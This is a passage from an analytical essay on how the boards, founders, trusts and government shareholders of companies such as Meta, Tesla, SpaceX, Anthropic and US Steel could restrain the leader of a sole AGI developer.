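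It would be difficult to find three independent experts, because a sole AGI developer would be the only place to do the most advanced research, and many would hope to work there or use its models. The charter could bar directors from taking jobs or research funding from the developer for some years after they leave the board, and set their pay high enough to make up for it.

An AGI developer's technical directors would also need time. Enron's directors spent between two hours and two days preparing for each meeting. Its audit committee could speak to Andersen without managers present, but none of the members whom the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed had ever called the firm about Enron between meetings. Technical directors at an AGI developer would probably have to treat the work as their main job and have their own staff to rerun important tests.

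## Founders who cannot be outvoted: Meta, Tesla, Uber and WeWork

Even full-time technical directors with their own staff would struggle to restrain a chief executive who could replace them, as Elizabeth Holmes could at Theranos. Founders usually get this power through dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others.

Suppose a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. A founder who owns a fraction x of the company has a majority of the votes when 10x > 1 − x, or x > 1/11, which is about 9.1%. With k votes per founder share, the threshold is 1/(k + 1).

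| Votes per founder's share | Stake the founder must exceed for a majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |

The directors of such a company can usually still dismiss the founder as chief executive, but they have little reason to try when the founder can replace them and reverse the decision.

### Meta: what the other shareholders wanted

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he held 60.8% of the votes in April 2026, almost all through shares with ten votes each, though he owned about 13% of the company. Eleven of the twelve directors count as independent under stock-exchange rules, but Zuckerberg alone can decide whether any of them stays.

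Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed that Meta give every share one vote. The proposal's sponsor says 88% of outside shareholders supported it in 2025, but it failed. It failed again on May 27, 2026, by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion votes. The newsletter analysis *Meta AGM Results* subtracts his votes from those against each proposal to estimate how everyone else voted.

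| Proposal in 2026 | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results for each class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess the data-protection risks of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Tie executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

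The method assumes that Zuckerberg voted against every proposal, as the board recommended. This is a safe assumption because every proposal received fewer than half as many votes in favour as he holds.

Without Zuckerberg's votes, the proposals on pay votes, equal voting rights and disclosure would have passed, although they would not have bound the board. The proposals on AI and child safety would have failed anyway. His control therefore protects his own position, but it did not override a majority of shareholders who wanted to restrain Meta. Giving every share of an AGI developer one vote would make its leader easier to remove, but the shareholders who removed the leader might want faster development.

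Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sue. In November 2025 Zuckerberg and other Meta directors agreed to a $190 million settlement of claims about failures to protect users' privacy, which was less than Meta's average daily operating income that year.

### Tesla: control with 22% of the stock

Tesla has only one class of shares, and Elon Musk owned about 22% of them in 2018, when the board granted him stock options that could be worth some $56 billion, which he would receive only if Tesla met demanding targets. Jones Day (2024) notes that 73% of the shareholder votes cast, excluding those of Musk and his brother, were in favour of the grant.

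Richard Tornetta, a stockholder with nine shares, sued Musk and six other directors over Musk's pay deal. In January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024) that Musk had controlled Tesla with respect to the deal, and it cancelled the options. According to Goodwin (2024), the court found that most of the board was beholden to him, including all four members of the committee that set his pay. It also called him a "superstar" chief executive and reasoned that when directors believe one person is uniquely important to the company, "even independent actors are likely to be unduly deferential". The stockholders' approval did not change the outcome, because Tesla had wrongly told them that the directors were independent.

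The ruling described what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Musk could not have outvoted the other stockholders, but the directors deferred to him as though he could.

On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's options. Cancelling a contract is supposed to return both sides to where they started. Richards, Layton & Finger, the law firm that acted for Tesla, explains in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Tesla CEO Compensation Plan* (2025) that this was impossible because Musk had already worked for six years and met every target. The court awarded Tornetta $1 in damages. The judges had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had done anything wrong (quoted in Morris James, 2026), and they did not settle the matter. Bell, Kristy and Grasso complain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* that this leaves many questions about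 controlling stockholders unanswered. The finding that Tesla's directors were beholden to Musk therefore remains the trial judge's view, but no higher court has endorsed it.

Delaware's legislature had by then answered one of those questions with a law passed in March 2025. Under it, nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controlling stockholder unless they have the right to elect a majority of the board, so Musk's 22% would no longer qualify. The law also protects most deals with a controlling stockholder if either a committee of disinterested directors or an informed majority of the other stockholders approves them. Directors are presumed disinterested if they meet the stock exchange's test of independence, and a stockholder needs substantial, specific facts to rebut this. Stockholders often look for such facts in company documents, but the law also narrowed which ones they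 can inspect.

The law's supporters wanted to make Delaware's rules more predictable and to keep companies from leaving, as Tesla did in 2024 by moving its legal home to Texas. Their concern about predictability was fair, since a company can hardly tell in advance whether a judge will consider its chief executive a superstar. But a sole AGI developer could easily have a leader who owns few shares and whom every director thinks irreplaceable, and the new definition makes such a leader's control harder to challenge.

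Musk also used his importance to Tesla to seek more voting power. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted at least 25% of the votes and threatened to build his AI and robotics products elsewhere if he did not get them. The threat was believable because he already ran another AI company, xAI. In October 2025 Tesla's chair warned stockholders that they might lose him, and in November they approved a new package with more than 75% of the vote. It could be worth about $1 trillion and bring him to roughly the share he wanted. Texas law let Musk vote his own shares this time. The other stockholders may have been right that he was worth the price, but they voted under the threat that he would take Tesla's most promising work to a company he controlled.

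### SpaceX: a chief executive whom the board cannot dismiss

In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became an AI developer by acquiring xAI. In June it raised about $85.7 billion by selling shares to the public, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed twelve days before the sale closed, sets out the terms. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Musk holds more than 90% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. After the sale he had about 82% of the votes and, based on the share counts in the filing, 46% of the company.

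Musk would keep control even if he sold most of his stake. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. He therefore only needs to keep more Class B shares than all other holders of that class combined, which would take less than 4% of the company.

The charter also says that only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chairman and chief executive. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that the board of an ordinary dual-class company, by contrast, keeps the formal authority to dismiss the founder, even if the founder can block it in practice. OpenAI's directors could announce that they had dismissed Altman and see who would support them, but SpaceX's directors could not lawfully do the same to Musk without his consent.

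SpaceX's other shareholders will find it hard to go to court. To sue the directors on the company's behalf, they must hold 3% of the shares, alone or as a group. At the offering price of $135 a share, 3% was worth about $53 billion, whereas Tornetta had needed only his nine Tesla shares. To put an ordinary proposal to a vote, a shareholder must own $1 million of shares or 3% of the total, and must also canvass the holders of at least 67% of the votes. SpaceX's shareholders may therefore seldom be able to show the extent of their disagreement through a vote, as Meta's did with Zuckerberg.

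### Uber and WeWork: founders who needed money

Travis Kalanick, who ran the ride-hailing company Uber, had shares with extra votes and the right to fill three of the board's eleven seats. His own shares carried only about 16% of the votes, according to a later lawsuit by Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had invested in Uber. But he had allies among the other early shareholders, and his opponents could not count on outvoting him.

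In the first half of 2017, a former engineer's account of sexual harassment led to an outside investigation of Uber's culture, and Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber for stealing trade secrets. On June 20, Benchmark and four other investors, who together had about 40% of the votes, sent chief executive Travis Kalanick a letter demanding that he resign immediately. Uber had lost about $2.8 billion the year before and would need to raise more money or list its shares, and a public revolt by its backers would have made either much harder. Kalanick, whose mother had died in an accident a few weeks earlier, resigned within hours, saying he wanted to spare the company another fight.

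Kalanick kept his seat on the board, however, and in September he filled two more without consulting the other directors. The board then agreed to move to one vote per share as part of an investment by SoftBank, a Japanese technology group. When the deal closed in January 2018, SoftBank and its partners bought most of their stake from existing shareholders at a price that valued Uber at $48 billion, about 30% less than in its previous fundraising. Kalanick's departure was probably not the main reason for the discount, since the scandals came before it and Uber was still losing billions.

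Adam Neumann had a much stronger legal position at WeWork, which rented out shared offices. When the company filed to list its shares in August 2019, his shares carried 20 votes each and gave him a majority of the votes. But WeWork had lost about $900 million in six months. It was counting on the listing to raise at least $3 billion, and it would get a $6 billion bank loan only if it raised that much.

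Investors had valued WeWork at $47 billion that January. Prospective shareholders disliked its losses, Neumann's control and his private dealings with the company, and by September its advisers were discussing a value below $15 billion. Neumann cut his votes to ten per share, which still left him a majority. On September 24, under pressure from SoftBank, also WeWork's largest outside investor, he resigned as chief executive and accepted three votes per share, which ended his majority. He could have voted out the directors who wanted him gone, but their replacements could not have supplied the money WeWork needed.

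In October SoftBank agreed to a rescue that valued WeWork at about $8 billion and offered Neumann up to $1.7 billion in share purchases, credit and consulting fees. He eventually received less, after SoftBank backed out of part of the deal and he sued. WeWork dismissed about 2,400 employees. Most of the company's lost value had probably never existed, but the payment to Neumann was a real cost of persuading a controlling founder to leave.

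Kalanick and Neumann gave way because Uber and WeWork needed money soon and the investors who could provide it objected to them. Zuckerberg doesn't depend on new investors in this way, because Meta earned $83 billion from its operations in 2025. When Meta's AI spending alarmed investors that October, its market value fell by $214 billion, according to the shareholder who proposed giving every share an equal vote, but Zuckerberg stayed in charge. Musk's SpaceX also raised enough in June 2026 to do without new investors for some time.

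An AGI developer would probably need outside money most while it was building its computing capacity, and least once it had AGI to sell. Funders who wanted the board to be able to stop the work would therefore have to use their bargaining power early. They could, for instance, pay in instalments that only the board could draw, so that a chief executive who defied the directors would run short of money. This would work only while the developer could not pay for its computers from its own revenue.

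### Whether a founder's control should expire

Meta's board defends Zuckerberg's voting control by saying it lets the company concentrate on the long term. Shareholders who care about the next quarter's profits might dismiss a founder whose plans take ten years to pay off. The founder of an AGI developer could make a similar argument about safety, because one whom shareholders cannot dismiss can hold back a profitable model for a year. But that founder could also release the model against everyone's advice, and nobody could correct the mistake.

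Bebchuk and Kastiel, in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue that a founder's control becomes harder to justify over time, even if it is worth having when the company lists its shares. The business changes, and the founder may no longer be the best person to run it. At Viacom, a media company, Sumner Redstone still had control in his nineties while others fought in court over whether he was mentally competent. A founder may also sell shares over the years but keep the votes, and so bear less of the cost of bad decisions.

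Suppose a project would cost a company $5 billion but bring its founder prestige they value at $1 billion. A founder who owned half the company would lose $2.5 billion on their shares and drop the project. A founder who owned only 10% would lose $500 million and go ahead. For the same reason, a controlling founder may refuse to give up the extra votes even when the company would be worth more without them.

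Bebchuk and Kastiel's remedy is a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder extend the period. The Council of Institutional Investors, in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), asked SpaceX for a seven-year limit. SpaceX's filing contained none. Its Class B shares lose their extra votes when a holder sells them, but not when they pass to family members or certain trusts, so Musk's family or those trusts could control the company after him.

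The evidence on performance partly supports the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have listed since 1980. Over their first three years, companies with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 percentage points. In 2025, 41% of all newly listed companies had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic has since filed to go public with a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

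Ritter's comparison does not show that founder control caused the better returns. Investors are most willing to accept weak votes in companies they are eager to own, so dual-class companies may have been more promising from the start. The comparison also covers only three years, which is too short to test Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument about what happens later. Railpen's *Pre-Declaration* (2026), a British pension investor's explanation of how it would vote at Meta, cites research finding that any early advantage fades rapidly. That is compatible with Ritter's figures, and together the two findings support a clause that lets founders keep control for some years and then removes it.

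A seven-year limit might be too long for an AGI developer, because the most dangerous decisions might come well before it ran out. The charter could instead end the founder's extra votes when the company became the only one developing the most capable AI, or when its models passed a stated test. But a founder who wanted to keep control could dispute whether either condition had been met, and would have much influence over the test results. The safer clause would set a fairly early date, which nobody can dispute, and let the other conditions end the founder's control sooner.

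## Anthropic's trust and founder share: two controllers over one board

Nobody can outvote Anthropic's seven co-founders on most matters that go to stockholders, but they control the election of only three of the company's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects the other four. Anthropic listed its shares with this arrangement in November 2026. Unlike Zuckerberg, who can replace any director at Meta, Anthropic's founders can't replace most of their board without help.

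### Trustees who choose one another

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company changed its charter at the end of a fundraising round to add Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The stock has no economic value, but at first it gave the trust one of five board seats. This was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the company's legal advisers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the board later grew to seven seats and that the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

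The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, so a trustee who loses the others' confidence can be out within a year without proof of misconduct. Stockholders have no part in these elections, but the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before making an appointment. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, its president and board chair, and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company listed on Nasdaq could not normally have an executive on such a committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board.

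*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the company's leaders and receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. It can probably do so only by asking the directors it elected to vote against those decisions.

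Anthropic's trust is legally a "purpose trust", whose trustees must pursue a stated aim rather than look after particular people. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critic's reading of an older charter, quotes a description of the trust agreement under which the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. An independent adviser told the critic, who had feared a loophole, that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. Even so, the company and its investors are unlikely to sue trustees for being too gentle with the company. By contrast, two attorneys general could sue over similar neglect at OpenAI's nonprofit, because it is a charity.

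### A single share with 50.1% of the votes

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a new founders' share, Class F, modelled on the Palantir founders' control of their software company. The class has only one share, which belongs to a company whose initial members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. It carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and selling more stock to the public does not dilute that percentage.

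The founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so Dario Amodei needs three of the other six. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of another Reuters report, points out that his position is weaker than Musk's at SpaceX. But one of the six is his sister, and the seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020. If there is no majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the votes of the Class A stock, which the public can buy. If Class A holders voted 60% to 40% for a proposal, the founders' votes would split 60–40 too, and the other stockholders would in effect decide. Seven people who all vote yes or no cannot tie, so this rule will matter mainly if one abstains or leaves.

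A founder stops being a member of the company that holds the share if they leave Anthropic, die, sell too much stock or are removed for cause. The share lapses once the number of founder members has been below three for 90 days. Ya Libnan reports that founders' successors also count towards this minimum, so the share could outlast the founders' careers. It has no fixed end date, such as the seven-year limit that the Council of Institutional Investors wanted at SpaceX.

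The founders could also keep their control with very little money at stake. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% without losing a say over the founder share. Bebchuk and Kastiel would object that such founders bear little of the financial cost of their mistakes. Small stakes also have an advantage at an AI developer, because founders with less to lose from a falling share price may find it easier to hold back a profitable model.

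### Who can elect, remove and veto

| Holder | Directors | Other powers |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects four of seven and can generally remove them | Advance notice of certain actions; no vote on general matters |
| Founders' company (Class F) | 50.1% of the vote for the other three | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| Public and other ordinary stockholders (Class A) | 49.9% of the vote for the same three | 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
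| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | None | Vote on certain limited matters, including some protections in the structure |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners (Class N) | None | No vote unless the law requires one |
| The board | Cannot remove its own members | Appoints and dismisses the chief executive |

The trust's power over its directors has two limits. First, filling one of its four seats requires an additional approval, according to Zinner. If that seat fell vacant and the approval did not come, the trust would have three directors out of six and could not win a vote alone. The second limit may apply once the founders' share lapses. The trust will then become the company's main controller, and the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Unless Anthropic's charter overrides Delaware's default rule for such boards, the trust could then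 remove its directors only for cause.

A tie on the board helps management. Under the charter in force shortly before the listing, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest, as loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, explains. (The author writes under a pseudonym.)

The rules for changing the trust matter even more. In 2023 they included a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement. Under the pre-listing charter, the Class T share could be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes agreed. loops found nothing else in that charter that would let stockholders override the trust and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement. After the company filed its prospectus in October 2026, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026)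 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Neither the founders nor outside investors can do so alone.

Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops wrote on October 7, and Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on October 22. An agreement on investors' rights and a voting agreement were also private. The trust is apparently a party to the voting agreement, and loops warns that it might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways. If it does, the trust has less freedom than it appears to have under the charter.

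The charter's public benefit clause gives the directors wide discretion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. As in any public benefit corporation, directors must balance this purpose against the interests of stockholders and others. An Anthropic director could halt a risky model or release it, and defend either decision as a reasonable balance. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.

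### If the trust's directors dismissed the chief executive

Suppose the four directors the trust elected believe the chief executive has hidden failed safety tests. The other three directors disagree, and at least four of the seven founders support the chief executive.

The four directors call a board meeting and vote to dismiss the chief executive, which passes four to three if a simple majority is enough. The chief executive loses the job but keeps a board seat, which neither the other directors nor the trust can take away. The board then appoints a successor. This could all happen in a day, but only if the four seats are filled and all four directors agree. With one seat empty, the vote would tie at three to three and the motion would fail, even though the chief executive's conflict of interest would rule out a casting vote.

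The founders' quickest response would be to appeal to the trustees. Without calling a stockholders' meeting, the trustees could remove the four directors and elect others who would reinstate the chief executive. If they decide this by majority, as they do appointments, three of the four trustees in office at the listing would be enough. The directors would therefore be foolish to act before they knew that the trustees would support them. OpenAI's directors made a similar mistake when they acted without being sure of Murati's support.

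If the trustees stood by their directors, the founders could do little with their own share. They could use it to keep the dismissed chief executive on the board and defeat a hostile stockholder proposal, but not to remove the trust's directors. Adding seats to the board would not work either, because in its S-1 Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the authorised seats. Delaware law normally requires the board to propose a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the four directors could refuse.

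The founders would then need the employees. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, the two groups could together override the trust, which could lead to a board that would reinstate the chief executive. At OpenAI in 2023, employees had no vote and had to threaten to resign. Anthropic's employees could lawfully get the same result without giving up their jobs or shares.

The employees would then decide the outcome, so the board would have to persuade them. A stockholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks to arrange, so the directors might have time to publish the test results and let employees question witnesses. If the evidence were strong, enough employees might refuse to join the founders. But the employees would probably own shares whose price had fallen on the news, and many would have worked for the chief executive for years.

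The directors could also respond drastically, by dismissing other founders for cause. If those founders lost their membership of the company that holds Class F, the share would lapse after 90 days with fewer than three founders as members. With all seven still members, at least five would have to lose their membership. The founders would surely dispute the cause in court, and few boards would dismiss most of a company's founders to save it.

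Money would be a less immediate threat than it was to OpenAI's board. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale, while about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the year after September 2026. A new chief executive could probably keep paying for computers for some time, but a long halt to releases would be harder to afford, since Anthropic's total commitments came to roughly $900 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, also reports that Google can tie promised funding to revenue targets. A board that paused sales might therefore lose that money, even though Google's new shares carry no ordinary vote.

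So the trust's directors could lawfully dismiss a chief executive whom the founders support, a power SpaceX's directors do not have over Musk. The dismissal would stand if the trustees held firm and enough employees declined to help reverse it.

### What the trust has done so far

The trust's main visible activity has been choosing directors. Its choices have included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and joined the board in April 2026. Loops infers that the trust also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

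The trust has been slow to fill at least one seat. Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on October 7. For more than four months, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break most ties. A careful search takes time, and there may have been no dispute that made the seat urgent. But in a sudden crisis, the trust's directors could not have won a vote on their own.

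Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. Still, trustees who hold no equity can have a financial interest in pleasing management if they may later work for the company. Banning trustees from such jobs for several years after they leave the trust would reduce the problem, though it might deter some good candidates.

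After Cuéllar left, the trust appointed Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. He joined Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced in July 2026. The S-1 lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, but none of the four is mainly known for it. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Their expertise may be enough for choosing directors, but it is less adequate for deciding whether to support those directors against a chief executive in a technical dispute, when the trustees would need outside experts to tell them who was right.

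The best-known example of restraint at Anthropic is the 2026 release of Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, to selected users only. Ya Libnan presents this as the company's own decision and mentions no role for the trust. The trustees may have recommended it privately, since advising on risks is part of their work, but the case does not show that they can restrain executives who want to go ahead. They have a regular opportunity to disagree in public, because Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in an annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust.

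### Secrecy, and the case for an override

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the blog AI Lab Watch, sets out the critics' main case. Stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that investors disliked. A similar worry still appeared shortly before the listing, in the headline of Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, about a safety mission that Wall Street could veto.

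The founders' share addresses much of that worry about investors. Class A holders have only 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot win without the founders unless the founders fail to agree. Kahn reports the opposite complaint from other critics, who say the public will have little say over the company's direction. Anthropic cannot satisfy both groups, and insulation from investors is easier to defend for a company that might have to give up profit for safety. The criticism about secrecy remains strong, because a director thinking of dismissing a chief executive needs to know exactly what vote would reverse the decision, and so do the employees who might cast it.

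Anthropic wanted directors who would properly weigh public and financial interests at what it called "key junctures" in its 2023 explanation, when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. Ordinary stockholders could punish directors for choosing the public's interest, and the trust removes that threat for a majority of directors. The company has also treated the trust as an experiment, which is a reason to keep a way of changing it. In its filing, the company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change" and calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

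Some kind of override is justified, because trustees who choose one another and answer to no voters could become complacent or pursue a cause of their own. If nobody could correct them, the trust would have the same fault as a permanent founder. But the founders and employees are a poor choice to hold the override. They are the people a cautious board would most need to restrain, and most of them work under the chief executive whom the board might want to dismiss. The charter of a sole AGI developer could instead require an outside body's consent to any change in the trustees' powers, or delay such changes until a dispute over a dismissal had ended.

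## Golden shares and government directors: US Steel, Comsat and Fannie Mae

A government is the most obvious outside body to hold a power of consent over a developer's charter, and governments already hold similar powers over other private companies. The United States has tried three arrangements. The first is a golden share, a special share that carries vetoes or appointment rights out of proportion to its economic value. The second is a right to appoint some of a company's directors, which a government may have even if it owns no shares. The third is to buy ordinary shares and vote them.

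| Company | What the government held | Seats on the board |
|---|---|---|
| US Steel, since 2025 | A golden share with vetoes over ten listed matters | One, plus approval of two other directors |
| Intel, since 2025 | 9.9% of the ordinary shares | None |
| Comsat, a satellite company, from 1964 | A right to appoint directors | 3 of 15 |
| Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, until 2004 | A right to appoint directors | 5 of 18 |

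### US Steel: a veto over ten decisions

The Japanese company Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy US Steel. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 as a threat to national security, but President Trump allowed it that June, after the companies accepted a national security agreement. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review note, describes the share created by that agreement as the US government's first golden share. Spotlight PA (2025) reports that Nippon Steel offered the share because the government might otherwise have blocked the deal permanently.

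Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the relevant article of US Steel's charter. Without written consent from Trump or someone he designates, the company may not:

- amend its charter;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home out of the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay the investments it has promised;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 18, 2027, or any other production site before June 18, 2035, except temporarily or because of events beyond its control;
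- depart from the government's recommendations on trade actions;
- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
- let its average spot prices over six months fall below 85% of a published index;
- take direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions;
- cut employees' base salaries before June 18, 2030;
- make material changes to its American sourcing of raw materials and steel, unless it intends them to benefit the company or its customers.

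Any such act without consent is legally void. When Trump leaves office, the right of consent passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The Harvard note also lists a veto over moving jobs abroad, which is not in this article and presumably comes from the confidential national security agreement.

Most of these clauses can only stop the company from doing something. But the clauses on investment and trade actions allow a veto over the company's failure to act, which amounts to an order to act. A charter for an AGI developer could use the same wording to forbid the company from ignoring its safety committee's instructions.

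Within three months, Trump used the golden share as a threat. In early September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City but keep paying the roughly 800 workers there. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that Trump would use his veto, and on September 19 it announced that it would keep supplying slabs to the plant indefinitely. AP's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision* (2025) quotes the White House as saying it stopped the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". US Steel declined to discuss this account, but the timing makes it plausible.

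Trump only threatened a veto, and the company had said there would be no layoffs, so the Harvard note overstates the episode by calling it a veto that saved 800 people from losing their jobs. The threat also avoided a legal argument that US Steel might have won. The plant's last blast furnace had been idle since 2023, the charter allows temporary idling, and the company could have argued that a plant with a full workforce was not idle.

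The veto kept the Granite City plant open but gave the president no right to make it produce steel. In December, *U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (2025) announced that the company would restart one of the plant's two furnaces. The furnace was running by March 30, 2026, with about 400 new employees. U.S. Steel attributes the restart to customer demand and ordinary business planning, though a company that has to keep a plant open has more reason to use it. From June 2027, U.S. Steel can close the plant without the president's consent.

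The golden share also lets the president appoint and remove one director (Holland & Knight, 2025), and the government approves two more (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Trump filled the seat two months after the dispute over Granite City, in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* of November 20, 2025. He chose David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, and delegated his vetoes to William Kimmitt, an under secretary there. The White House had not needed a director to learn of the Granite City plan, because US Steel had announced it. An AI developer might start a dangerous training run without announcing it, and a government with no source of information inside the company would not know to use its veto.

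The golden share has since affected US Steel's bargaining with its union. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg Law report, explains that the union began the 2026 talks with some job protections it would normally have had to negotiate. But the share does not stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants, a chief worry of the union when it opposed the takeover, so the union had to bargain for that protection itself. A tentative contract in November includes $4.5 billion of investment at sites the union represents, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026).

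### Intel: a large shareholder that votes with the board

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel cost far more and gives it much less formal power. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion. Intel calls the holding passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government must vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions.

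This makes the board harder to challenge. If all shareholders voted, opponents of a board proposal would need about 55.5% of the shares that the government does not own. In a filing quoted in TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*, Intel warned that the stake "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders".

The government still has a lot of authority over Intel. About two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over alleged conflicts of interest. Tan met Trump, kept the job and agreed to the sale. Trump could put that pressure on Tan before the government owned any of these shares, and the voting agreement did not limit it.

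### Comsat: whom did the president's directors serve?

The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 authorised a new company, Comsat, to represent the United States in a global satellite system, which was later called Intelsat and managed by Comsat. Comsat would belong to private investors and have a monopoly on American access to the system. Some senators filibustered the bill, objecting that taxpayers had paid for much of the technology. The act included several public safeguards, among them three directors appointed by the president with the Senate's consent.

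Telephone and telegraph companies, which could own up to half of Comsat's shares, elected six of its 15 directors, and the other stockholders elected six more. The president appointed the remaining three, who could not win a vote alone but would decide one if the two groups disagreed. Such a disagreement was realistic because AT&T, the largest stockholder, also owned undersea cables that satellites might replace. A few government directors can therefore have considerable power, but almost none if the other directors agree.

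The act did not say whether the three government directors owed loyalty to the public or to the stockholders. Herman Schwartz, a law professor, examined this question in *Governmentally Appointed Directors in a Private Corporation* (Harvard Law Review, 1965). The answer would matter whenever the two interests conflicted, for instance if Comsat could cut its prices further than its regulator required.

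The case for loyalty to stockholders rested on the act's description of Comsat as a profit-making company, not a government agency. Ordinary company law applied to anything the act did not cover, and that law gave every director the same duties. Investors had bought their shares on these terms. A further, practical worry was that the other directors would stop confiding in colleagues who seemed to be working against the company.

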